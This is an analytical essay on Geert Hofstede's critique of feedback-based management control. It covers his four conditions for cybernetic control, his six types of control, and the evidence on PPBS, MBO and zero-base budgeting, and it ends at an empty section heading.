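# Hofstede's "The Poverty of Management Control Philosophy" and the limits of feedback control

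## The thermostat model of management and Hofstede's objection to it

Management control means making sure that people's work produces the results an organization wants. Managers do it with budgets, targets, reports and performance appraisals. In *The Poverty of Management Control Philosophy* (*Academy of Management Review*, 1978), Geert Hofstede argued that many of these systems are ineffective, and he blamed the cybernetic philosophy behind them. In this philosophy, a manager can steer an organization roughly as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, by setting a standard, measuring the result, comparing the two and correcting the difference. Hofstede proposed instead that workers control themselves in routine industrial work, and that control of other work be treated as a political matter.

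Hofstede is best known for *Culture's Consequences* (1980), his comparison of values in forty countries, but he first trained as a mechanical engineer. According to *Geert Hofstede’s Biography*, the curriculum vitae on his website, he worked incognito as a factory hand in Amsterdam in 1955 and then spent ten years in professional and managerial jobs at three Dutch industrial companies. In the 1960s he became head of personnel at a textile mill. One of his sons recalled in Social Science Space's *Geert Hofstede a paradigms paternity* (2021) that he began to wonder there about the "internal productivity" of the workers. He then did a part-time doctorate in social science, with a thesis on budgeting, *The Game of Budget Control* (1967).

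Hofstede's thesis shows that he did not oppose budgets. Looking back on it in *Management Control of Public and Not-for-Profit Activities* (1981), he described its main theme as gamesmanship, the idea that a budget motivates people best when they regard the target as a challenge worth meeting and accept the risk of missing it. He had also advised strongly against tying financial incentives to budget results, because budget standards are unavoidably arbitrary. By 1978, when he was teaching management at a European institute in Brussels, he had moved from asking how to run a budget well to asking where that kind of control makes sense at all.

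### What management control covers

Hofstede's 1981 article takes its definition of management control from the American accounting scholar Robert Anthony, who in 1965 defined it as "the process by which managers assure" that the organization gets the resources it needs and uses them effectively and efficiently in pursuit of its objectives. Pollanen (2007), in *Review of Management Control Systems in Their Organizational and Environmental Context*, defines efficiency as achieving given results with as few resources as possible, and effectiveness as attaining the organization's objectives.

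Anthony placed management control in the middle of three layers. In the layer above, strategic planning, people decide the objectives. The layer below, operational control, makes sure that specific tasks get done. A manager in the middle layer therefore receives objectives that are already set. This division obscures the question Hofstede came to regard as the most crucial, which is whether a clear objective exists.

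Pollanen reports that other scholars also criticized the definition for leaning on accounting and leaving out planning, day-to-day operations and the organization's environment. Pollanen prefers a broader definition, proposed by E. A. Lowe in 1971, that includes adaptation to the environment. But under Lowe's definition, the organization still measures employees' work against sub-goals so that somebody can correct the discrepancy. That even the broader definition keeps this feedback loop suggests how natural the idea seemed. Hofstede noted that in Eastern Europe the equivalent of "management control" was called "applied cybernetics".

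### The loop, step by step

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and its simplest device is the negative feedback loop. Hofstede called this loop the dominant model of a control process and the thermostat its dominant analogy. He matched the parts of a thermostat to the parts of a management control process. The table follows his matching and adds an invented example of a workshop that plans to make 1,000 chairs in March.

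| Step | Thermostat | Budget | The chair workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the target | Someone sets the dial to 20°C | Management fixes the planned cost | €40,000 for 1,000 chairs |
| Measure | A sensor registers the room temperature | Accountants record the actual cost | €46,000 for 1,000 chairs |
| Compare | The device compares actual and set temperature | Accountants subtract plan from actual | €6,000 over, or 15% |
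| Feed back | A signal goes to the heating | A variance report goes to the responsible manager | The workshop manager gets the report in early April |
| Correct | The flow of heat changes | The manager intervenes in the work | The manager cuts overtime, and April's 1,000 chairs cost €41,000 |

A variance is the gap between plan and outcome. The feedback is "negative" because the correction acts in the opposite direction to the variance. Too much spending leads to less spending, as too much heat leads to less heating.

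A little algebra (not Hofstede's) makes plain what the last step takes for granted. Call the variance in month $t$ $v_t$, and suppose each correction removes a fraction $k$ of it, so that

$$v_{t+1} = (1-k)\,v_t.$$

In the workshop $k$ is 5/6, so the variance falls from €6,000 to €1,000, and in May it would fall to about €167. If the manager overreacts so much that $k$ is greater than 2, the cost swings above and below the target by a larger amount each month. If the manager has misread the cause and the remedy makes matters worse, $k$ is negative and the variance grows. Unlike a heating engineer, who knows the sign of $k$ before installing anything, a manager may not know it in advance.

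The basic loop also cannot change its own target. Hofstede described two ways of extending it. With "feed-forward", the manager acts on outside information before any deviation appears, for instance by buying timber early after hearing of a price rise, and the ordinary loop corrects any remaining error. With a second-order loop, a higher level of management monitors the first loop and resets its target, for example from €40,000 to €43,000, or overrules the correction. Hofstede classed the basic loop and both extensions as cybernetic models. Adding loops has limits, because each new loop needs its own standard. When he discussed organizations that survive drastic change, he observed that judgment or politics sets the standards of the second-order loop.

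Even a budget for ordinary commercial work can go wrong if the feedback loop controls the wrong quantity. Hofstede retold a case from his 1967 book about a sales office that refused to pay car expenses beyond the budget limit. At the end of each month, all the salesmen were sitting at their desks. Car expenses fell, but sales and profits dropped sharply. The loop controlled car expenses perfectly, but the company needed to watch the ratio of sales to costs. Hofstede concluded that where an activity has both measurable inputs and measurable outputs, managers should budget for the two together. Based on the few studies available, he thought such budgets could be quite effective under appropriate leadership, and that the leadership mattered more than which version of the technique a firm bought.

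### The objection of 1978

Hofstede's objection to feedback control is limited. In the abstract of the 1978 paper, he divided the processes that managers try to control into two groups. For routine, industrial-type processes, he found a "homeostatic paradigm" more suitable than the cybernetic one. For non-routine, non-industrial processes, he recommended a "political paradigm", meaning control through power, negotiation and settling conflicting interests. He wrote that attempts to force the cybernetic paradigm on the non-routine group "are bound to fail".

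Hofstede named two such attempts. The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) is a method of budgeting by programs and their outputs. The US Defense Department adopted it in the early 1960s under Robert McNamara, who had come from the top management of Ford. In Management by Objectives (MBO), a superior and a subordinate agree on goals and later assess the results against them. Both had spread widely through American public bodies, and Hofstede judged the results poor.

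Hofstede's "bound to fail" is a strong claim because it attributes failure to a poor fit between the model and the work. This rules out the explanations a consultant usually gives when a system disappoints, that the client introduced it badly, gave up too early, or should have looked harder for the right measures. It also makes the claim easier to test, because a few clear successes of PPBS on non-routine work with disputed aims would count heavily against it.

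The organizational psychologist Karl Weick had already listed doubtful assumptions in the systems view of organizations in 1974, and Hofstede quoted his advice to "be suspicious of thermostats". Hofstede wrote in 1981 that managers were not suspicious enough because the model is attractive and has been so successful where it applies that people also use it where it doesn't, without noticing its assumptions.

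### The living cell

Hofstede wanted to replace the thermostat with the living cell as a model of management, even for routine work, where one would expect the thermostat to do best. A cell's internal processes can keep it in equilibrium while its surroundings change, provided the surroundings do not become too hostile. It needs no outside controller to monitor and correct it. Hofstede used the image in 1981, citing the 1978 paper.

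In a workplace, this means self-control. One person or work group does all the measuring, comparing, feeding back and intervening, and is linked to the rest of the organization only by the standard the organization sets. In the chair workshop, the company would still decide how much a chair may cost. But the crew would keep its own daily tally of wasted wood, notice a problem on the second day, and change the blade, with no need to send a variance report up to an office and get an instruction back in April. Hofstede pointed out that this goes against a principle of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", who wanted to separate the people who control work from the people who carry it out.

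Hofstede argued in 1981 that people do not respond to control the way radiators do. When people are part of a process, a manager no longer fully knows what an intervention will do. People can also respond to a control system by changing the numbers instead of the work. Hofstede called this pseudo-control and thought the risk of it grows as the system becomes more formal. He considered moving control down to the people who do the work one of the most promising ways to avoid it.

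The theoretical backing came from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose Law of Requisite Variety holds, roughly, that a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. Suppose ten different faults can upset the cost of a chair and, under any one response, each fault would lead to a different cost. A manager with only two remedies, cutting overtime and changing the supplier, can reduce the ten possible costs to five at best. A crew with a fitting remedy for each fault could reduce them to one. Hofstede argued that because much of the variety in outcomes comes from the people who do the work, only they can vary their responses enough to regulate it.

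This seems right, within limits. The purchasing department may well have better remedies for disturbances that come from outside the workshop, like the price of timber. The article also offers no measured comparison of self-controlled and externally controlled groups, so its case rests on reasoning. Hofstede called self-control "homeostatic" rather than "cybernetic", yet by his own description the group runs the whole cybernetic cycle. Norbert Wiener, who founded the field in the 1940s, meant cybernetics to cover animals as well as machines, so a cell would have counted as cybernetic. Hofstede's two paradigms for routine work use the same mechanism and differ in who operates it and how much the operators can see.

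Self-control also leaves someone outside the work group to set the standard. A crew can keep the cost of a chair at €40 without having any say in whether €40 is sensible, or whether the firm should be making chairs. That is tolerable when everyone accepts the aim, but letting the work group run the feedback loop doesn't settle disputes about the aim, which is why Hofstede needed the political paradigm as well.

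### What changed between 1978 and 1981

Readers often confuse the 1978 paper with the 1981 article and credit the earlier paper with some of the later one's content. Hofstede wrote the 1981 article as a visiting scientist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research center near Vienna. It grew partly out of a workshop on control in public and non-profit organizations, held in Brussels in April 1979 with twenty-eight participants. In the 1980 draft of *Management Control of Public and Not-for-Profit Activities*, Hofstede referred to the 1978 paper as an earlier essay on the subject.

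The clearest change is in the tests for deciding what sort of control an activity allows. In 1981 Hofstede asked four questions:

- Are the objectives unambiguous?
- Are the outputs measurable?
- Are the effects of management interventions known?
- Is the activity repetitive?

Hofstede notes in a footnote to the article that he had already discussed objectives, outputs and repetition in 1978, so the question about interventions is the addition. He also notes there that the organization theorist James Thompson had used this question in 1967, together with one about agreement on preferred outcomes.

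A loop can have a clear target and good measurements and still fail at the last step, which is the problem of the unknown $k$. Hofstede's example was replacing a project manager when results disappoint. The change may not help. Even if results improve afterwards, the improvement may be the delayed effect of something the dismissed manager started, and higher management will then draw the wrong lesson about what works.

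Hofstede's 1978 abstract describes two paradigms, one for routine work and one for all other work. In the 1981 article, he uses four questions to distinguish six types of control, and he narrows "political control" to cases where objectives are ambiguous.

By 1981 Hofstede had become somewhat more favorable to the thermostat model. In 1978 he had preferred the homeostatic paradigm for routine processes, but in 1981 he called a cybernetic model appropriate for relatively routine situations and brought in the living cell as a protection against pseudo-control. He also wrote that MBO can work under certain conditions, chiefly where results are unambiguously measurable. This was only a limited retreat from his 1978 verdict of "bound to fail", because that verdict concerned only non-routine work, and he cited the 1978 paper among his sources for the point about measurable results.

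## Why feedback fails without clear goals, measurable results and repetition

Hofstede's four questions of 1981 double as the premises of an argument:

1. To control an activity by feedback, managers need a settled standard to compare results with.
2. They need a result that someone can measure.
3. They need to know which intervention will correct a deviation.
4. They need a next round in which to use what they learned from the last one.
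5. Many activities, especially in public and non-profit organizations, lack at least one of these.
6. So feedback cannot control those activities.

The conclusion follows if all four needs are absolute, but Hofstede's own classification is more lenient. He wrote that the cybernetic model applies fully only where an activity meets every condition, and "marginally" in two further cases. In one, the activity happens only once, but the person in charge is an expert who has learned from similar activities elsewhere. In the other, nobody knows beforehand what an intervention will do, but the activity repeats and managers can find out by trial and error. Write $A$ for unambiguous objectives, $M$ for measurable outputs, $K$ for known effects of interventions and $R$ for repetition. His position (the notation is not his) then comes to

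$$\text{feedback applies} \iff A \text{ and } M \text{ and } (K \text{ or } R).$$

Feedback control requires clear objectives, measurable outputs, and at least one of known effects or repetition. Only three of the sixteen combinations of these four conditions pass. Hofstede meant the test for single activities, not whole organizations. For example, a car maker has a public relations department whose output nobody can measure, and a ministry may have an office that processes a countable number of forms.

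### Disputed goals

In Hofstede's example of a prison, the director wants maximum security, the psychiatric staff want the best chance of rehabilitation, and the higher authorities want the lowest cost. Suppose escapes rise and the director responds by locking prisoners in their cells for twenty-two hours a day. The correction works by the director's standard but creates a new deviation by the psychiatrists' standard, because the prisoners can't attend therapy. A governing board could combine the three aims into one weighted score, but the parties disagree about the weights.

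Objectives can be unclear even without such conflict. People may agree that unemployment should fall and still disagree about whether a particular scheme would reduce it. A new drug may change a hospital's role in treating a disease before the staff have settled on new aims.

The first condition can be met without agreement among members, though. Hofstede also counted an objective as unambiguous when a central authority or dominant coalition has enough power to impose it. A ministry with the power to make cost the prison's only objective would meet the condition, even if the psychiatrists objected.

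A second feedback loop can revise a bad target, but judgment or politics still sets the second loop's standards, as Hofstede observed. Suppose the ministry raises the prison's target for therapy hours whenever more than 40% of released prisoners reoffend within two years. The target now responds to results, but somebody still chose the 40% threshold, and chose reoffending over escapes or cost as the trigger.

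This answer is correct, but it applies equally to the chair workshop, where somebody outside the loop decided what a chair may cost. Every stack of feedback loops depends on a standard set outside it, so that can't explain why feedback suits chairs but not prisons. The difference is that nobody in the workshop disputes the target, whereas the three parties in the prison do, and adding loops there would give them more numbers to disagree about.

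### Results that nobody can count

Hofstede used "measurable" to mean quantifiable, and he counted a yes-or-no record of whether a planned event took place as a marginal case. He asked how anyone would quantify the output of a peacetime army, a public relations department or a ministry of education. In such cases managers can measure inputs, mainly money and staff time, but have no comparable measure of output.

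Hofstede called it a fallacy that people can quantify anything if they look hard enough for the right measure, and he used PPBS to argue against it. In his account, the promoters of PPBS took the idea of product management from private business, where outputs are measurable, and applied it to government programs. They assumed that by "trying harder" they could resolve ambiguous aims and find acceptable surrogate measures for results they could not measure directly. He reported that most observers considered PPBS a failure. It had obscured political choices and matters of judgment with techniques and paperwork, and it cost more than it was worth.

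This is weaker evidence than the word "fallacy" suggests. Many of the programs had ambiguous objectives as well as unmeasurable outputs, so their failure doesn't show that measurement was the cause. Paperwork can also make a budgeting system fail even when its measures are good. Whether a reform failed also depends on whose expectations it is judged by. Hofstede cited a German researcher, Hans-Ulrich Derlien, who found that PPBS-inspired reforms in the German federal bureaucracy had failed by the reformers' expectations but succeeded by the users' much more modest ones. The record of PPBS is a good reason to distrust the next government-wide search for output measures, but it can't show that any particular activity lacks a usable measure.

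A count is useful for feedback only if it rises and falls with the result that managers care about. People can always count something, such as the number of exercises an army holds, but if the result they care about is deterrence, there is little to check the count against until deterrence fails.

Hofstede himself supplied the best case for looking harder for measurable results. At the Brussels workshop in 1979, Arend Hulshof described control in a Dutch social welfare organization. Nobody could measure its real output, which was its contribution to the well-being of everyone it existed to serve, but its managers could count the clients served and calculate the average time spent on each. Hulshof thought these figures would be meaningful only if the professionals sorted clients by the time needed to reach an acceptable level of help.

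An invented example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose help with a form should take 2 hours and help for a family in crisis 20. Two teams each work 280 hours:

| | Forms | Crises | Clients | Hours per client | Standard hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 5.6 | 280 |
| Team B | 80 | 2 | 82 | 3.4 | 200 |

When the clients are sorted into categories, Team A is exactly on standard and Team B has used 40% more time than the standard for its cases, even though Team B looks far more efficient on the raw count.

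With an acceptable classification, Hofstede wrote, the organization could move from control by subjective judgment to trial-and-error control, to which "a cybernetic philosophy does apply". What can be measured is therefore not fixed, and it depends partly on the people involved, because he required a surrogate to be acceptable to them as well as sensible. Acceptance was the difficulty in Hulshof's case, where the professionals tended to resist classifying their cases. Hofstede described a usable classification as likely, not as already in place. Even a successful one would measure the supply of help but not well-being.

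The case also weakens the claim that forced attempts at feedback are "bound to fail". If improving the measures can make an activity suitable for feedback control, a disappointed consultant may sometimes be right that the client should have tried harder.

### Unknown corrections and one-off activities

The remaining two conditions belong together, and the equation for the chair workshop shows why each can stand in for the other. Add a term $e_t$ for luck, such as an illness or a change in the price of timber:

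$$v_{t+1} = (1-k)\,v_t + e_t.$$

After the manager cut overtime, the variance fell by 5/6, from €6,000 to €1,000. If luck alone can move the monthly figure by up to €3,000 either way, $k$, the share of the variance that the correction itself removes, could be anything from 1/3 to 4/3. Across a dozen similar corrections, the luck mostly averages out and the manager gets a usable estimate of $k$. A manager who makes the correction only once can't learn $k$ from the result, and so has to know it already.

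Hofstede's example of an intervention with unknown effects is replacing a project manager. Higher management gets only one observation of the outcome, and the predecessor's delayed results are mixed into it. He thought education had the same problem on a larger scale, because the authorities almost never know how their interventions affect what students learn. Uncertainty doesn't always rule out feedback control, though, because he counted an effect as known if managers could put a percentage on the risk.

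Repetition matters because people learn from it. According to Hofstede, budget systems never work well in their first year but may do so after four or five cycles. At the end of a unique program or campaign, people may know how they should have run it, but by then this knowledge "is of little help to anyone".

But few activities are unique in every part. Hofstede largely accepted this, and treated the work of a doctor or a social caseworker as repetitive because each new case recombines familiar elements. Joseph Bower, who had studied resource allocation at a large American firm, wanted senior managers to review investment proposals in successive phases. Hofstede took up this proposal, which he read as advice to make a one-off activity repetitive. So managers can sometimes create the fourth condition, repetition, as they can the second.

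All this is hard to reconcile with Hofstede's statement that cybernetic control systems "do not learn". He argued that they prevent an activity from learning by keeping it on target. But learning is his only reason for asking about repetition. He also said that a cybernetic model can represent trial-and-error control, in which an organization learns from its own failures.

The statement holds up if "learn" means learning which target to aim at, which the American organization theorist Chris Argyris called double-loop learning. The workshop manager can learn from the monthly variance that cutting overtime lowers costs, but not that customers now prefer benches. Even so, "prevent" is too strong, because managers who miss a target month after month despite sensible corrections have some evidence, from the feedback loop itself, that the target is wrong.

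### The record of zero-base budgeting and MBO

Zero-base budgeting (ZBB), one of Hofstede's two other test cases, began at Texas Instruments, and Jimmy Carter promoted it as governor of Georgia and later as president. Managers divide a department's work into activities and describe what each would achieve at several levels of spending, including zero. Decision-makers then rank these options and fund them in order until the money runs out.

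Reports on ZBB were discouraging, and Hofstede quoted the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky: "Some butterflies were caught, no elephants stopped". Hofstede blamed the volume of paperwork, which soon made informed decisions impossible, and the naive expectation that managers would submit proposals that might abolish their own jobs. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is one of his four conditions. As he described it, ZBB is barely a feedback system, since the ranking takes place before anyone spends the money, so its record is of little use for testing his argument.

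MBO is a better test, because it does compare results with a standard. Some of its defenders at the time offered cybernetics as the theory that MBO had been missing. Bromiley and Euske (1986) explained in *The Use of Rational Systems in Bounded Rationality Organizations* that MBO assumes a chain of objectives running from the organization's highest goals down to its smallest activities, so somebody has to know how each link contributes to the next. For example, a health agency may want to eradicate tuberculosis in a region, but it can't use that goal to judge a mobile treatment unit this year. It gives the unit a target for X-rays per day instead, and nobody may know how much those X-rays contribute to eradication.

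Hofstede gave two reasons why management by objectives (MBO) tends to fail where outputs can't be measured. First, superiors and subordinates who agreed on the objectives will not agree on whether the subordinate met them. Second, MBO separates objectives from the resources needed to reach them, which he thought bore little resemblance to how organizations work.

Hofstede's evidence included a 1974 study by John Ivancevich. *The Effects of MBO on Performance and Satisfaction* (Thompson, Luthans and Terpening, 1981) reports that Ivancevich used archival records to follow performance in two groups with MBO and a control group without it. Performance improved significantly in one MBO group, but the improvement in the other was not significant. He also tracked grievance rates at three plants as a measure of satisfaction, and grievances rose significantly. Because this was a private business with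 recorded performance, the study gives modest support to Hofstede's claim that MBO can work where results are measurable. It had no group with unmeasurable results, so it can't support his contrasting claim about MBO in those settings. Thompson and colleagues also described a 1978 experiment in a bank where several performance measures did not differ significantly between the MBO and control groups, which suggests that measurable results don't guarantee MBO's success.

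Thompson and colleagues then tested MBO in a state agency that helps disabled people find work. They trained twelve supervisors in one region, who set quantified objectives with 23 counselors. Another 23 counselors in two other regions served as a control group. The records covered nine months before the change and eighteen months after it. The table gives the $t$ statistic for the trend in each measure over those eighteen months. Values above roughly 2 indicate a rise that is unlikely to be due to chance.

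| Monthly measure | MBO region | Control regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referrals of possible clients | 2.87 | 1.91 |
| Clients accepted | 2.39 | 1.70 |
| Rehabilitation plans written | 3.18 | 1.61 |
| Clients rehabilitated (in work for 60 days) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All four added together | 4.09 | 2.61 |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that MBO seems effective even with the vague objectives of government agencies, which directly challenges Hofstede. Their detailed results are less favorable to MBO. The counselors found more clients and wrote more plans, but the number of clients who got and kept a job, the measure closest to the agency's purpose, did not change. The combined score rose partly because it gives a referral the same weight as a rehabilitation.

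The result doesn't fit Hofstede's account neatly, since rehabilitations could be counted. His third condition may explain it better than his second. A counselor knows how to write more plans but may not know how to get an employer to keep someone for sixty days. Eighteen months may also have been too short for the extra clients to complete the program.

Bromiley and Euske described another case from Mark Covaleski and Mark Dirsmith's study of two hospitals. The administrators introduced a tightly connected, hospital-wide MBO system to reduce costs, and the operating staff rejected it. The hospitals eventually replaced it with a version in which each unit set and pursued its own objectives. This is roughly what one would expect from Hofstede's first condition if people within a unit agree on their aims more than people across a whole hospital do.

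Still, both the praise and the condemnation of MBO came mostly from studies that could not separate its effect from whatever else was happening. Hunter, Jensen and Rodgers (2014), in *The Control Group and Meta-Analysis*, found that five of the 71 studies in a 1981 review of MBO, and six of the 70 in a 1991 review, had a control group and compared results before and after MBO was introduced. Bromiley and Euske observed that organizations adopted such systems anyway. Other governments took up PPBS years after the US federal government had dropped it, and in 1979 the US Army began appraising its officers with what was essentially MBO.

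Later research has better measured the effects of public performance management, a broader family of targets and measures. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* pooled 2,188 effects from 49 studies and found a small average effect. This is evidence against the claim that measurement always fails in government, although the average mixes activities that meet Hofstede's conditions with activities that don't. Verbeeten (2008), in *Performance management practices in public sector organizations*, concluded that such practices may increase the quantity of work without affecting its quality, which resembles the pattern in the rehabilitation agency.

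In *The use of performance measurement systems in the public sector* (2014), Speklé and Verbeeten used the term "contractibility" for clear goals, undistorted measures, and managers who know and control how the work produces results. These are close to Hofstede's first three conditions. They also added a variable he had left out, the purpose for which managers use the figures. Nyenrode's *Effective performance management in the public sector?*, an account of their research, reports that using the figures as incentives can be dysfunctional and presents exploratory use as an alternative.

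### Two ways to choose wrongly

Hofstede borrowed a distinction from statistics to describe how managers misjudge whether the conditions for feedback hold. A statistician makes a Type I error by rejecting a true hypothesis and a Type II error by accepting a false one. In Hofstede's analogy, managers make a Type I error when they don't use feedback where the conditions hold, and a Type II error when they use it where the conditions don't hold. Martin Landau and Russell Stout reached the same analogy independently in 1979.

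Hofstede thought that public and non-profit organizations make many small Type I errors because their staff traditionally care little about cost and effectiveness. Type II errors are rarer and larger. They occur when a government imposes a sweeping technique on work that depends on judgment or politics. His examples were planning-programming-budgeting systems, management by objectives and zero-base budgeting.

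Hofstede used Hulshof's welfare organization to illustrate a Type I error, and the example shows how hard Type I and Type II errors can be to tell apart in practice. Until the professionals had classified their cases, the organization had no meaningful measure, so managing by client numbers would have been a Type II error. It was making a Type I error only because it could have created the conditions for feedback and hadn't.

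The same problem arose when Hofstede softened "bound to fail" in 1981 and allowed that MBO and a simplified ZBB "may work" under certain conditions. For ZBB this meant considering changes of perhaps 15% up or down instead of cuts to zero, and leaving decisions to people who know the activities. The later wording is more accurate but harder to refute. If MBO succeeds in a government office, a defender of Hofstede can reply that the office's results must have been measurable after all. To rule out that reply, researchers would have to classify each activity by the four questions before the new system starts, then see where it works.

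## Political and judgmental control as alternatives

Hofstede's 1981 article offers a way to classify an activity before anyone installs a control system. It arranges his four questions as a decision tree with six outcomes. Feedback applies at least marginally to routine, expert and trial-and-error control, but not to intuitive, judgmental or political control.

### The decision tree

The tree starts with objectives. If they are ambiguous, the outcome is political control, whatever the answers to the other questions. If they are clear but nobody can measure the outputs, even through a surrogate that the people involved accept, the outcome is judgmental control. Where objectives are clear and outputs measurable, the last two questions decide among the remaining four types:

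| | The activity repeats | The activity happens once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers know the effects of interventions | Routine control | Expert control |
| Managers don't know them | Trial-and-error control | Intuitive control |

Managers can write precise rules for routine control, and workers can often run it themselves. For a one-off job such as a building project, Hofstede recommended an expert who does such jobs repeatedly, but he warned that the expert may ignore what the regular staff know. Trial-and-error control has no rigid rules, so managers have to analyze their successes and failures afterwards. Intuitive control means finding someone the organization trusts to work out the remedy. One of Hofstede's examples was leading a demoralized football club back to success, where the leader usually has no time for trial and error.

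A single organization can need all six types. An invented hospital might look like this:

| Activity | Situation | Type of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washing linen | Daily, countable, with known remedies for faults | Routine |
| Installing a patient-record system | Happens once here, but the project leader has done it elsewhere | Expert |
| Reducing missed appointments | Countable every week, but nobody knows which reminders work | Trial-and-error |
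| Rebuilding an emergency department after a mass resignation | Vacancies are countable, but the situation is new and the remedy unknown | Intuitive |
| Comforting dying patients | Everyone shares the aim, but nobody has an acceptable measure | Judgmental |
| Deciding the future of the maternity ward | The board, the midwives and the town want different things | Political |

Calling the whole hospital "judgmental" or "political" would not help any of these managers. An activity can also change type. Once the hospital has tested enough reminders to know which ones work, it can use routine control for missed appointments. Hofstede also wrote that routine control tends to become trial-and-error control when people are part of a process, because managers usually learn about human behavior by trial and error. On a strict reading, this leaves very little human work in the routine category, the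 only one to which he thought the cybernetic model fully applies.

The tree is also much less detailed where feedback fails. Eight of the sixteen combinations of answers lead to political control and four to judgmental control, so each category covers very different kinds of work. Political control includes both a vague ten-year vision for the hospital and a vaccination campaign that half the town opposes, even though the campaign's managers know exactly how to run it and can count the doses.

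### Control by judgment

When nobody can measure an output, somebody has to assess it subjectively, and Hofstede thought the organization's power structure determines who does. One person or coalition may have the final say. In the hospital, the head nurse might decide that the care of dying patients has slipped and change the staffing. Elsewhere, several people may have to negotiate a judgment before anyone can intervene. If no judgment is possible, even an activity in the judgmental category is controlled "only by accident or not at all".

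Negotiated judgment is hard to tell apart from political control, because people who agree on an aim may still bargain over whether it has been met. The head nurse, the doctors and the chaplain may all want dying patients to be comfortable, but each also has a department to protect when they judge whether the patients are comfortable.

Hofstede suggested policy analysis and program evaluation as tools for such work. In both, a special team audits an activity's financial, political and psychological effects. He acknowledged that ordering an audit is itself a political choice, that decision-makers may well reject the findings, and that the analysts bring their own biases. He preferred these audits to PPBS, MBO and zero-base budgeting mainly because they avoid the naive assumptions and heavy paperwork of those systems.

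### Settling a disputed objective

Hofstede listed five ways in which organizations turn an ambiguous objective into one that people can work with. The maternity ward can illustrate them:

- **Hierarchy.** A higher authority sets the objective, which is then unambiguous for everyone below. The health ministry orders the ward to close by June.
- **Rules.** A fixed policy settles the matter, though the choice behind it is basically arbitrary. The hospital closes any ward with fewer than 500 births a year.
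- **Negotiation.** The settlement becomes the objective. The midwives accept fewer beds, and the board keeps the ward open for low-risk births.
- **Experts.** An outside obstetrician reports on which option would be safest. What matters for resolving the ambiguity, Hofstede wrote, is whether managers find the expert credible, whatever the expert really knows.
- **Crisis.** Under stress, people see fewer alternatives. Hofstede's example was the oil crisis of 1973–74, which forced a decision on the Alaska oil project after a long conflict between conservation and energy demand.

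Once people at the top have settled the objective, lower levels of the organization can use other types of control. For example, closing a ward by June is a one-off job with a clear target, so the hospital could give it to an expert.

All five methods can produce an objective that is clear but not sensible. They also make it hard to classify activities in advance, because the answer to the first question, whether the objective is clear, depends on whom one asks. The objective is clear to a porter moving beds out of the maternity ward, but not to the board, which may have to reopen the argument in September.

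Hofstede argued that organizations often choose investments through power, negotiation and salesmanship, and that people often use economic analysis only to justify choices they have already made on other grounds. People rarely check the economic assumptions afterwards.

### The political model and the garbage can

Hofstede proposed two models for work that feedback can't control. In the political model, people act rationally in what they see as their own interest, but the combined result is not rational for the organization. He found elements of this model in Michel Crozier's account of power games in the French tobacco monopoly and in a textbook that describes twenty-eight "ploys" for budget negotiations and how to counter them. An observer who knows what people value can partly predict what they will do. For instance, the midwives will defend their ward and the finance director will question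 its cost.

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen introduced the "garbage-can" model in 1972. Hofstede drew on a 1976 book in which March and Olsen illustrated it with data from schools and universities in the United States and Scandinavia. In the model, people often don't know what they want. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing come and go more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to meet. For example, the hospital board might discuss the maternity ward late one evening, when the two members who care most about maternity have gone home and the finance director has been looking for space for a new scanner. The board might then give the ward's rooms to the scanner, largely without considering maternity care.

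The political model therefore assumes rational individuals in an irrational system, and the garbage-can model drops the assumption that individuals are rational. People in the garbage-can model mainly want a picture of the world that makes sense to them. This gave Hofstede a reason to take rituals seriously. He thought that some meetings, reports and uses of experts relieve stress and hold a group together, and that managers are wrong to regard every ritual as useless.

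March and Olsen also described a cycle in which people's beliefs shape their actions, individual actions shape what the organization does, the organization affects its environment, and people learn from the results. Hofstede treated the feedback loop as a special case of this cycle and matched breaks in the cycle to his own questions. He matched people's inability to learn from results to unmeasurable outputs, and actions with unpredictable results to interventions whose effects are unknown. He also described a break that his tree has no question for, in which people may receive the signal but fail to act on it, for example because they are following a standard procedure. An activity can therefore pass all four of Hofstede's tests and still go wrong because a manager files the variance report and does nothing.

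### Vague models, biased judges and powerful boards

Hofstede admitted that his alternatives predict how control will work much less precisely than cybernetic models do, but he argued that "a vague model that corresponds to reality" is still better than a precise one that doesn't.

This is a good reply to the promoters of PPBS. A manager who recognizes the maternity dispute as political will at least not expect a figure for cost per birth to settle it. But the reply assumes that the vague models correspond to reality, and we can check that only if we know what they rule out. The political model suggests that a department's budget depends on its bargaining power as well as its measured needs, which a researcher could find to be false. The garbage-can model is much harder to refute, because some story about who was present will fit almost any decision afterwards.

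Hofstede's most testable prediction about judgmental and political control came from his research on national cultures. He had found less tolerance of uncertainty in France, Japan and Germany than in India, Great Britain and Sweden. Where tolerance was lower, he expected both types of control to rely more on formal rules and less on unstructured negotiation.

Hofstede's reply doesn't help with bias. If the head nurse favors the ward she used to run, nobody has a measure that could prove her wrong. A second judge might disagree with her, but might also share her bias. He wanted people who study such control to study values too, which could explain a biased judgment but not correct it.

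The objection about power is more serious. Hofstede counted an objective as unambiguous even when a powerful board imposes it, so the tree doesn't distinguish between aims people share and aims they only comply with.

The choice of a form of control can favor one side, as Beck Jørgensen and Larsen (1987), in *Control*, showed with the example of a bus queue. A businessman does well if passengers bid for their places, while a single mother would probably do better under voting than under bidding. Their real-world example was the Danish debate over research planning, in which education ministry officials wanted to control research themselves and many university researchers wanted self-government. Choices in Hofstede's tree can also favor one side. For example, a finance department gains influence if it can persuade everyone that outputs are measurable. Beck Jørgensen and Larsen also counted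 voting and open dialogue as forms of control. Hofstede's list of ways to settle an objective includes neither, unless "negotiation" is read broadly enough to cover them.

In Hofstede's defense, he was describing how organizations settle their aims, and he did not recommend that the strongest party win. Calling a decision political also makes it harder to present as technical. But his scheme has no standard for judging whether the settlement was fair.

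### Thompson, Ouchi and later reviews

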